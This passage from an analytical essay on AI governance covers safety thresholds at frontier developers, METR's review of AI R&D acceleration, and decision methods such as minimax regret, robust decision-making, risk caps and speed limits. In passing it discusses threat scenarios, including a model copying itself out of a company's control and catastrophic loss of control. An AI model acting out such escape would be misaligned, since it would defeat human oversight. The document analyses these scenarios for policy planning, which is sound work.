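| Clear evidence that it has or will imminently have such a model, and that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
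| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These clauses reverse the burden of proof, because doubt about competitors releases Anthropic from the duty to delay, whereas doubt about its own model led to more caution. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies. The duty to delay seems unlikely to take effect, since it requires either a clear lead or good evidence about the safety of every serious competitor, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

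OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The company itself judges whether it has met these conditions. Google DeepMind recommends some of its measures to the whole industry, arguing that they do society much less good if only one company follows them, and says that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

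All three companies have some way out of their safeguards if their competitors are careless. In June 2026 they still disagreed about who should remove this exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would mostly give another the lead, and that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories to agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

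### The threshold for automated AI research

The most recent decision concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic considers its threshold for such AI met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, meaning two years of progress in one, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

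Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made that progress far faster than it would otherwise have been. The company wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and its argument that steady progress isn't one is reasonable. Still, a developer that keeps adjusting a threshold as its models approach it will have trouble persuading outsiders that the threshold constrains it.

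The standard of proof has also changed. Under version 2, stricter safeguards applied unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold, whereas the new threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The change mattered almost at once. In its August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

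Nobody could rule out a factor of 2 from an estimate of 1.97, so a rule-out threshold would have applied in July. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Relying on expectations makes sense here because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the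 research behind it has taken place, and Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened.

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

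Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans such as recording and analysing all critical AI development work, doing ambitious security research, and testing its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to find flaws, but does not oblige it to pause. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a testing goal of this kind for its weapons classifiers in October. Heavily redacted risk reports must also go to an outside reviewer. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its latest policy on 2 December.

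The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors, though Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

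The six-week delay is some evidence against the critics, since the company paused without a binding duty to do so, but it is short. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls it "very substantial" given how close together the American companies are. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and asks for legislation that would impose speed limits on every developer.

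## Robust decision-making and minimax regret

A developer that follows a rule-out threshold knows when to add safeguards, but it still has to judge whether its whole plan is good enough when the danger could be anywhere from slight to severe. Robust decision-making is a way to judge this without settling on a probability. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them.

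In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out RAND's version of the procedure. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. This is broader than Knightian uncertainty because it includes disputes about values.

### Testing plans against many futures

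In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. Analysts and the people affected list the options, the uncertain factors outside their control, and the measures of success.
2. They build a computer model linking these, and run every option through hundreds to millions of scenarios.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option does badly.
4. They revise the options to cope with those conditions, often by adding a trigger for changing course, and run the scenarios again.
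5. They show the remaining trade-offs to the decision-makers, who choose.

Lempert and colleagues divide the work between people and computers. People are better at inventing options and spotting patterns, but they tend to ignore facts that don't suit them, so a computer searches for cases in which a favoured plan fails. Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of scenarios and under the parties' different values.

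In the running example the only uncertain factor is the probability of danger, so the search takes a few lines of arithmetic. In the wide range, 1% to 40%, staged release is worse than refusal whenever the probability is above 25.9%. To address this weakness, the developer might add a small trial before the staged release. Suppose the trial cuts the benefit of a safe system from $70 billion to $60 billion, and the loss from a dangerous one from $200 billion to $80 billion. The revised plan is worth $(60 − 140p) billion, which is still positive at 40%. The decision-makers have to weigh its disadvantage compared with plain staged release if the probability is 1%, $8.7 billion, against its advantage if the probability is 40%, $42 billion.

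Plans that can change course tend to do well in this procedure. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated it on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century and found that no fixed policy was robust. A better strategy was Safety Valve, which sets an environmental target but relaxes it if compliance costs too much.

In an analysis published in 2010, Lempert and David Groves, also at RAND, gave the procedure a more practical test by applying it to the long-term water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. The plan became very expensive when rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. Letting the agency adjust the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes, and also expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner eliminated more than 80%. Nobody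 had to estimate how likely a dry future was, but the agency had a working model of its water supply. There is no comparable model of frontier AI.

Researchers still use the procedure in other fields. For example, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies it to green urban design and its effect on stress. In AI policy, it seems to have been recommended but not yet carried out in full. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that plans built on one contested forecast end in gridlock or overconfidence. Developers' policies have no response ready for cases such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Mengesha therefore proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their intended responses to a library of scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis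 Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision-making to governments that must choose which emergency capabilities to build, with a review whenever conditions cross a signpost agreed beforehand.

### Minimax regret

To judge a plan against the alternatives, analysts need a measure of how far it falls short. Decision theorists call this regret, meaning the difference between what an option yields and what the best available option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, a decision-maker finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. For an option f and a set of probabilities C, the figure is

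R(f) = max { best available E_P[u] − E_P[u(f)] }, over every P in C.

Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 because he thought Wald's minimax rule was far too pessimistic when applied directly to losses. The economist Charles Manski later applied Savage's rule to medicine, where a planner has to assign treatments based on limited trial data.

For the running example, the largest regrets in billions of dollars are:

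| Option | Range 1% to 20% | Range 1% to 40% | The two outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 136 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Staged release with safeguards | 21.7 | 38 | 200 |
| Refuse | 89 | 89 | 100 |

Staged release yields 21.7 less than immediate release at a 1% probability of harm, and 38 less than refusal at 40%. The largest regret from refusal is 89, at 1%. A developer minimizing maximum regret would therefore choose staged release in both ranges, while one following maxmin expected utility would refuse in the wide range.

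The rules differ because minimax regret counts a forgone benefit as a loss, whereas under maxmin refusing counts as no loss. Unlike maxmin, minimax regret also depends on the bottom of the probability range. If new evidence raised the bottom to about 12% and left the top at 40%, the developer would switch to refusal under minimax regret.

If the developer ignores the range and computes regret from only the two outcomes, safe and dangerous, it chooses refusal, as the last column shows. An option's regret is always largest at one end of a range, so this calculation gives the same answer as a range from 0% to 100%. It therefore includes the case where danger is certain, in which staged release falls short by 200, even though the developer knows that the probability of danger is at most 40%. If the bottom of the range is 1%, staged release remains the choice under minimax regret until the top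 reaches about 59%, compared with about 26% under maxmin. An institution using minimax regret still has to defend an upper limit, but the limit can be much looser.

The case for going ahead depends on how much damage the example assumes. If a dangerous system did a hundred times more damage, staged release would lose $131 billion on average even at a probability of 1%, and a developer following minimax regret would refuse in both ranges.

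Manski has also shown that the minimax-regret rule often leads a planner to split a population between treatments. In the wide range, offering the staged release to about 85% of customers would cut the largest regret from 38 to 32 if benefits and harms both shrank in proportion. For AI the harms may not shrink, because one customer could be enough to make a weapon.

Climate economists have used minimax regret for similar reasons. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin decisions as often too conservative and cites 2012 work in which Iverson applied minimax regret to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. Iverson treated the climate's sensitivity, the damage from warming, and the weight policymakers put on growth as deeply uncertain.

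### Fixing safety research before anyone knows what works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a regulator who must decide how much computing power a laboratory has to devote to safety research, before anyone knows how productive that research will be. In the paper's model, the laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control along the way. The regulator tries to lower that chance without taking too much computing power from customers or delaying progress too long.

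Gan considers 13 scenarios for how safety research might work. In one, it is only a quarter as productive as expected. In others, its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, and in three, it also makes models more capable. For every fixed division of computing power, Gan calculates the regret in each scenario, which is the probability of catastrophe minus the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the true scenario could have reached with a fixed division. In the main case, where customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, the minimax regret rule raises safety research's share of computing power to 14.5% and takes all of the increase from customers.

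Committing early adds little risk in ten of the 13 cases. The regulator's ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case, and by at most 0.28 with the larger budgets that Gan tried. In the three cases where safety work also advances capability, ignorance adds up to 5.90 points. That maximum is 4.86 points if customers have no use for the computing power freed when capability research ends, in which case the rule also takes some computing power from that research.

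The three cases are different because they change how much customers lose under a rule. If safety research speeds up progress as a side effect, customers lose less than the regulator had allowed for, and an informed regulator would have used the difference to require more safety. Finding out whether the side effect exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. If Gan's model is roughly right, a regulator with money for one investigation should study the side effect.

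A division of computing power can have low regret and still leave a high probability of catastrophe. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen division leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe, yet its regret is zero because no other fixed division on Gan's list does better. The comparison also leaves out rules that change over time. When Gan assumes that the regulator knows how safety research works, the best fixed share lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.68%. A rule that starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and then tapers off lowers it to 51.01%. That 6.67-point gain is larger than the maximum regret from ignorance, so insisting on a constant share may do more harm than committing early. All these probabilities depend on assumed inputs, so they are useful for comparing rules but are very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

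### Break-even probabilities

An institution sometimes doesn't need to estimate a range, because it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which break-even analysis can calculate. In the running example, immediate release is better than refusal when the probability of danger is below 9.1%, and staged release is better than refusal when it is below 25.9%. This settles the choice between staged release and refusal for the narrow range but not for the wide one, which extends above 25.9%.

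Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate a break-even probability for human extinction. They imagine a benevolent planner who can keep the economy under human control, with consumption growing at 1.75% a year, or let AI take over, with growth of perhaps 30% a year and a chance that everybody dies at once. If W₀ is the total value of the future under human control and W_A its value under well-behaved AI, the planner accepts any probability of extinction below

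p* = 1 − W₀ / W_A.

The answer depends almost entirely on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

| θ | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can become, and people today are already close to it, so faster growth adds little benefit to weigh against extinction. When θ is 1 or less, there is no limit. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5 because most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1.

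How close people are to the ceiling depends on a less visible assumption about the minimum consumption needed to stay alive. The published figures match a calculation in which people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if somebody spending $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the same formula would give a baseline break-even of about 9% instead of 0.28%. A more cautious planner would still accept much less risk, but the 0.28% figure depends too heavily on the assumed minimum to serve as a safety standard.

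Jones (2025) found a similar sensitivity in a model where AI raises growth to 10% a year. With θ at 1, society would accept a 33% one-time risk of extinction, and with θ at 2 or 3 it would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even a society with θ at 3 would accept about 25%, because its members would mostly be swapping one risk of death for another. These figures depend on how people value money and life, so no test of an AI system could settle which is right.

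Break-even analysis works better when the decision is smaller. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and looks for the best amount to spend on making it safer. If s is the share of national income spent, the best amount satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, which Jones puts at 0.01 or more. The calculation uses a risk of 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of an average person's consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8% of national income. In Jones's fuller model, spending cannot reduce half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of national income every year for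 a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When Jones varies all the inputs at random, the average is above 8%, and in most cases the answer is at least 1%, even though the calculation puts no value on future generations.

Jones's model also has a break-even risk, below which the best amount to spend is zero. With the baseline figures, it is about 0.24% over the decade. If spending were only a fifth as effective, it would be about 1.2%. Someone who shares the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% should therefore want to spend heavily, while someone who shares the superforecasters' 0.38% for the whole period to 2100 might reasonably want to spend nothing, unless they also care about people not yet born. The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which is a guess and which Gan's regulator doesn't know either.

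### Who writes the lists

Regret depends on which options somebody has put on the list. Suppose a defence ministry adds a fourth option to the running example, which is to refuse the system and spend $50 billion on defences against similar systems built elsewhere. If such systems are safe, the money is wasted. If they are dangerous, the country ends up $225 billion better off. In the wide range, the regrets in billions of dollars become:

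| Option | At 1% | At 40% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Staged release with safeguards | 21.7 | 98 | 98 |
| Refuse | 89 | 60 | 89 |
| Refuse and build defences | 136.3 | 0 | 136.3 |

A regulator following minimax regret would not choose the new option, because it does so badly at 1%. Yet adding it changes the choice from staged release to plain refusal. There is a reason for the change, since a country that could have built defences and didn't has lost something real. But it is still a serious weakness in a political process, because a group that wants a system refused could get its way by proposing a plan that nobody will adopt. Expected value and maxmin don't have this problem, because under either rule a third option doesn't change the ranking of the other two. A regulator that uses regret should at least fix the list of options before calculating, and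 check whether dropping those that would never be chosen alters the result.

Robust decision-making also depends on which scenarios the analysts choose. Suppose they call an option acceptable if it comes within $30 billion of the best one, leave out the ministry's plan, and spread their scenarios evenly over probabilities of danger from 1% to 40%. Staged release is then acceptable in 92% of the scenarios, refusal in 65% and immediate release in 16%. If they spread the scenarios from 20% to 60% instead, staged release is acceptable in 43% and refusal in all of them. Counting scenarios amounts to giving each one the same probability, although the analysts had said they could not assign probabilities.

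The objection applies more to the counting than to the rest of the procedure. Analysts would find that staged release becomes worse than refusal at 25.9% no matter how many scenarios they drew, as long as some fell on both sides of that threshold. The threshold is probably the most useful result of the exercise. But no search can find a failure that the model leaves out, so the procedure gives no protection against harms nobody has imagined.

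### Staying near a best guess

Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way of looking for robust options. The user sets a best guess and a minimum acceptable result, then prefers the option that can tolerate the largest error in the guess and still meet the minimum. Suppose the developer's best guess for the probability of danger is 10%, and it wants an average gain of at least $10 billion. Immediate release falls short even at 10%, and refusal gains nothing at any probability. Staged release meets the minimum until the probability reaches about 22%, so it is the most robust option, with a margin of about 12 percentage points.

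The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has long objected that this search starts at the guess and stops at the first failure. Suppose a company expects 10 million people to use its model. One safeguard works only up to 20 million users. Another fails only between 18 and 22 million. Info-gap ranks the first safeguard higher because the second fails closer to the guess, even though the second works over a far wider range. Sniedovich also showed that the method is a version of maximin applied around the guess.

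A method that judges options by the margin for error around a single best guess is a poor fit for severe uncertainty, in which the guess may be badly wrong. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by a factor of hundreds, and the margin around any one of them means little. The method makes more sense where there is a decent estimate to start from, such as the error rate of a tool that an insurer has tested.

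### Whether good enough is good enough

Both info-gap and RAND's procedure involve satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that meets a standard without looking for the best one. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad find satisficing more defensible as a rule for long-term policy than decision theorists usually do. Part of their case draws on voting theory. A policymaker can treat each scenario as a voter who approves of every option that is good enough in that scenario, then choose the option with the most approvals. This avoids having to judge how much better one option is than another in futures that are hard to compare.

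They also take seriously the worry that the rule may seem attractive only because people quietly assume that most of the scenarios are likely, which is the problem with counting them. Another worry they take seriously is that satisficing may be unnecessary, since a decision-maker who cares about robustness could choose the most robust option.

The running example suggests an answer to the second worry, at least for public bodies. If a government will not accept an average loss above $50 billion at any probability in the wide range, and wants a gain of at least $50 billion if the danger turns out to be at the low end, only staged release meets both conditions. If it will accept no average loss at all, only refusal meets the standard. In both cases the choice of standard determines the decision, and a minister can defend a standard in public more easily than a probability or a formula for regret.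 But as with the range in maxmin, officials should fix the standard before they do the calculation.

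## Caps, deadlines and sandboxes built for the worst case

A regulator that has set a standard still needs a rule that meets it, and it usually knows less than the company it regulates. Some economists therefore look for the rule with the best guarantee, meaning the best result if everything the regulator doesn't know turns out as badly as possible. The rules they arrive at are simple, such as a cap on how far or how fast a technology may spread.

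### Free development up to a hard limit

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that privately learns about the harms and benefits of a risky technology while developing it. The firm can stop at any point but can't undo what it has built. At any estimate of the danger, it wants to go further than the regulator does, for example because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything at all.

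They prove that the best guarantee comes from a fixed entry fee followed by free development up to a hard limit. Below the limit, the firm pays nothing extra for going further, so it reacts fully to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too. At the limit, the firm has to stop whatever it believes. The fee equals the profit the firm would expect if it learned nothing. Information can only help the firm, so it will always be willing to pay.

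The running example can show this if the planned immediate release is counted as 100 units. Each unit earns the developer $1 billion if the system is safe and costs it $1 billion if the system is dangerous. Society's gain or loss includes the developer's, and a dangerous system also does outside harm of $0.09 billion times the square of the number of units. At 100 units, society gains the usual $100 billion or loses the usual $1,000 billion.

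Suppose both sides start with a 20% probability of danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit is the number of units, L, that maximizes the sum of the developer's and society's expected payoffs. Here that sum is 1.2L − 0.018L², which peaks at about 33 units, and the fee is $20 billion. At that limit, a developer that learns nothing produces no net gain or loss for society on average, so the regulator's average result is the fee. If the developer learns something, that result is at least as good.

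### Why a tax alone can fail

With no limit and no tax, a developer that puts the probability of danger at 20% expects to earn $0.6 billion per unit and keeps expanding. Society's expected loss is $120 billion at 100 units and $17.4 trillion at 1,000 units.

A tax of $0.7 billion a unit would stop a developer that had no new evidence about the danger. But suppose the developer runs the system, sees no accident, and lowers its estimate of the danger to 14%. It now expects $0.72 billion a unit before tax, just enough to cover the tax and continue. At 1,000 units society would lose about $11.9 trillion on average, far more than the $0.7 trillion the tax would raise. A higher tax only raises how confident the developer must be that the system is safe, and at $1 billion a unit the tax blocks even a system known to be safe.

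Koh and Sanguanmoo call this state "weak optimism", in which the firm is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same evidence would stop. They show that for a wide class of rules, including a flat tax, the worst way for a firm to learn is through bad news that could arrive at any time but hasn't yet. This is a natural way to learn about rare, sudden harms such as an engineered pandemic. People who infer that AI is safe because it hasn't caused a catastrophe so far are learning this way.

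The failure depends on harm growing faster than scale. If outside harm in the example grew in proportion to the number of units, a flat tax of about $0.82 billion would make the developer stop exactly when society wanted it to. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale also prevents unlimited losses, and a hard limit is the extreme case of such a tax.

The limit that provides this guarantee also stops a developer with excellent evidence of safety. The regulator would like to let that developer continue, but a developer with weak evidence would also ask to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the limit should move only when the regulator itself learns something, which is a strong argument for giving regulators their own experts. They compare their rule to the "regulatory sandboxes" that more than 50 jurisdictions had set up for financial technology by 2020, and that the EU's AI Act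 requires for AI. The comparison is loose, since many sandboxes are mainly places to test a product before release.

A more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only what the firm might learn. The regulator still needs a starting probability of danger to set the limit. In the example, a starting probability of 1% gives a limit of about 1,090 units, almost eleven times the planned release, while 40% gives a limit below 6. A regulator that knows only that the probability is between 1% and 40% still has to choose a figure, as it would under maxmin expected utility.

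### Limits on speed

People also learn about a technology by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. In this model, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the caps according to how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and it revises them as it learns. The firm pays no fee, and it pays no tax below the cap. When the firm is keener on the technology than society is, it does society no harm by scaling up more slowly than the cap allows, because it will hold back only when it sees a good reason to wait.

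The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will still want to follow later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. The other rules include payments below the cap that the regulator would later want to change. This consistency is valuable because many ambiguity-averse plans lack it, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed with urn examples.

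Amodei's proposed law also includes speed limits, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He recommends that a company wait before using a new model to build the next one. This would limit how often the company builds a new model, but not how much better each one is, so the company could respond by making each model a bigger advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap would limit the total advance by a given date.

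### Promising a risk cap and a deadline together

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) contains the most detailed proposals for slowing AI development in one country. In it, a group of AI forecasters gives the US government four options.

| Option | Example | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models |
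| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power |
| Older models for research | Only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Which models do the research |
| Risk cap | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The group thinks the risk cap is the best option if a government can carry it out competently, because it rewards anything that lowers the danger, including safer but more expensive designs. The group admits that 1% a month is "enormously high", whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also thinks the United States can delay for only about a year before China catches up.

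Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk cap and a development deadline when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In an earlier paper, Gan used minimax regret to choose how to divide computing power. In the 2026 paper, the regulator wants promises that hold at every level of productivity it cannot rule out.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe would happen now if none had happened yet. Some of it comes from operating the current model and some from moving to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The calculation then runs as follows:

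1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come within about 11 days on average. The cap for the whole industry is 0.0492 a month, and the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Reducing it 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the cap needs at least 17.2 months of research.
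4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30 months.
5. Since 17.2 divided by 30 is about 0.57, nobody can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value.

In symbols, the minimum number of months is

T = ln(57) / (0.236 × a) = 17.2 / a,

where a is productivity relative to the fitted value and 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth of safety knowledge. At half the fitted productivity, the research would take more than 34 months, so no rule could keep both promises.

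Productivity of at least 0.57 of the fitted value is necessary but not quite sufficient, because a company that puts everything into safety develops nothing. In Gan's plan, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether it can keep both.

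At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed at the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, another version of the plan reduces that loss to 4.1% and also leaves a risk of about 8%.

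### Where the numbers come from

Gan is open about the inputs, which nobody has measured:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of full-speed development, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability with risk assessments and a cap | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
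| Delay before a rival catches up | About 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Number of frontier companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Division of the hazard between operating models and advancing them | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Productivity of safety research at its usual share of computing power | Removes 8.3% of later hazard a month | Gan's fit to the figures above |

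The AI Futures Project offered its probabilities "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. To fit the productivity of safety research, Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start causes the fall from 75% to 40%. The fitted value is therefore how productive safety research would have to be for the group's guesses to be right, and researchers have not observed it.

Gan also chooses the cap, setting it so that a company that slows down just enough to obey it uses up exactly a year of delay at the fitted productivity. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability of catastrophe, the cap falls in proportion and the 0.57 stays the same. A cap written into law would stay fixed, so if full-speed development carried a 10% risk and safety research worked as well as before, the final model would be only about four times over the original cap, and about 0.2 of the fitted productivity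 could be enough. The 0.57 is therefore little guide to real safety research, but the method is useful because it shows which quantities a regulator would need to find out.

The main assumption is a lower limit on the productivity of safety research. If productivity could be arbitrarily small, a regulator couldn't guarantee any cap that requires safety research to make the final model less dangerous. The regulator now has to defend a figure for research productivity, which is also difficult, instead of a probability of catastrophe. That is probably some progress, since researchers can test whether a safety method works on present models. They can't yet test whether it will work on much stronger ones, and this matters a great deal. If half of what they learn early is lost as models improve, Gan's learn-first plan needs research to be more productive than the fitted estimate.

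A monthly cap also gives less protection than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%. Gan's plans do much better because the hazard stays well below the cap most of the time. A law containing only the cap would not ensure this, but a limit on the total hazard over the whole period would.

### When a rival may overtake

Gan represents the rival only through a deadline. This hides a hard choice between obeying the cap and meeting the deadline, because a company that must obey the cap will miss the deadline if safety research is less productive than expected. Obeying the cap requires 25 months of delay at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A rule meant to keep a company from losing control of its own AI can therefore raise the chance that a less careful developer reaches the same capabilities first.

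Suppose that full-speed development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and slower development 2%, but a rival that overtook would carry a 40% risk. If the rival is harmless unless it overtakes, slowing down lowers the total risk only while the chance of being overtaken is below about 20%. A regulator that doesn't know whether that chance is 5% or 50% can't use maximin to decide, because both options could end in catastrophe.

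The AI Futures Project has a reasonable short-run answer to the worry that China would catch up if American companies halted. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but expects China to need about a year to catch up after a halt, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. American companies could also speed up again if China came close. And since they can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, China could get the results almost at once if they raced ahead. This answer depends on noticing in time that China is close, and on a government being willing to reverse its own safety rule.

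Rivals' behaviour also depends on the rule. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed and the risk rises.

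When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the winner has an 80% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 1,000. Winning is worth −120 on average, so a firm with no competitors would not build AGI. But if somebody else will build it anyway, dropping out is worth −200 on average, so the firm is better off trying to win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the danger while investing billions in the race.

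The model partly contradicts the argument that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. If a firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. But clauses like Anthropic's, which depend on what rivals do, are a weak form of commitment.

It also finds that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they also make it safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few competitors and lower it in a crowded one. The economists suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, or starting a cautious public project. This argument is about firms' resources, so it doesn't count directly against a cap on how far they may take the technology.

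### What an agreement would have to supply

An agreement with the rival would lengthen the deadline in Gan's calculation. If both sides could accept three years of delay instead of one, the company would have 54 months, and the necessary productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.32. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic limits can gain about a year at most, while international ones could gain years and possibly decades.

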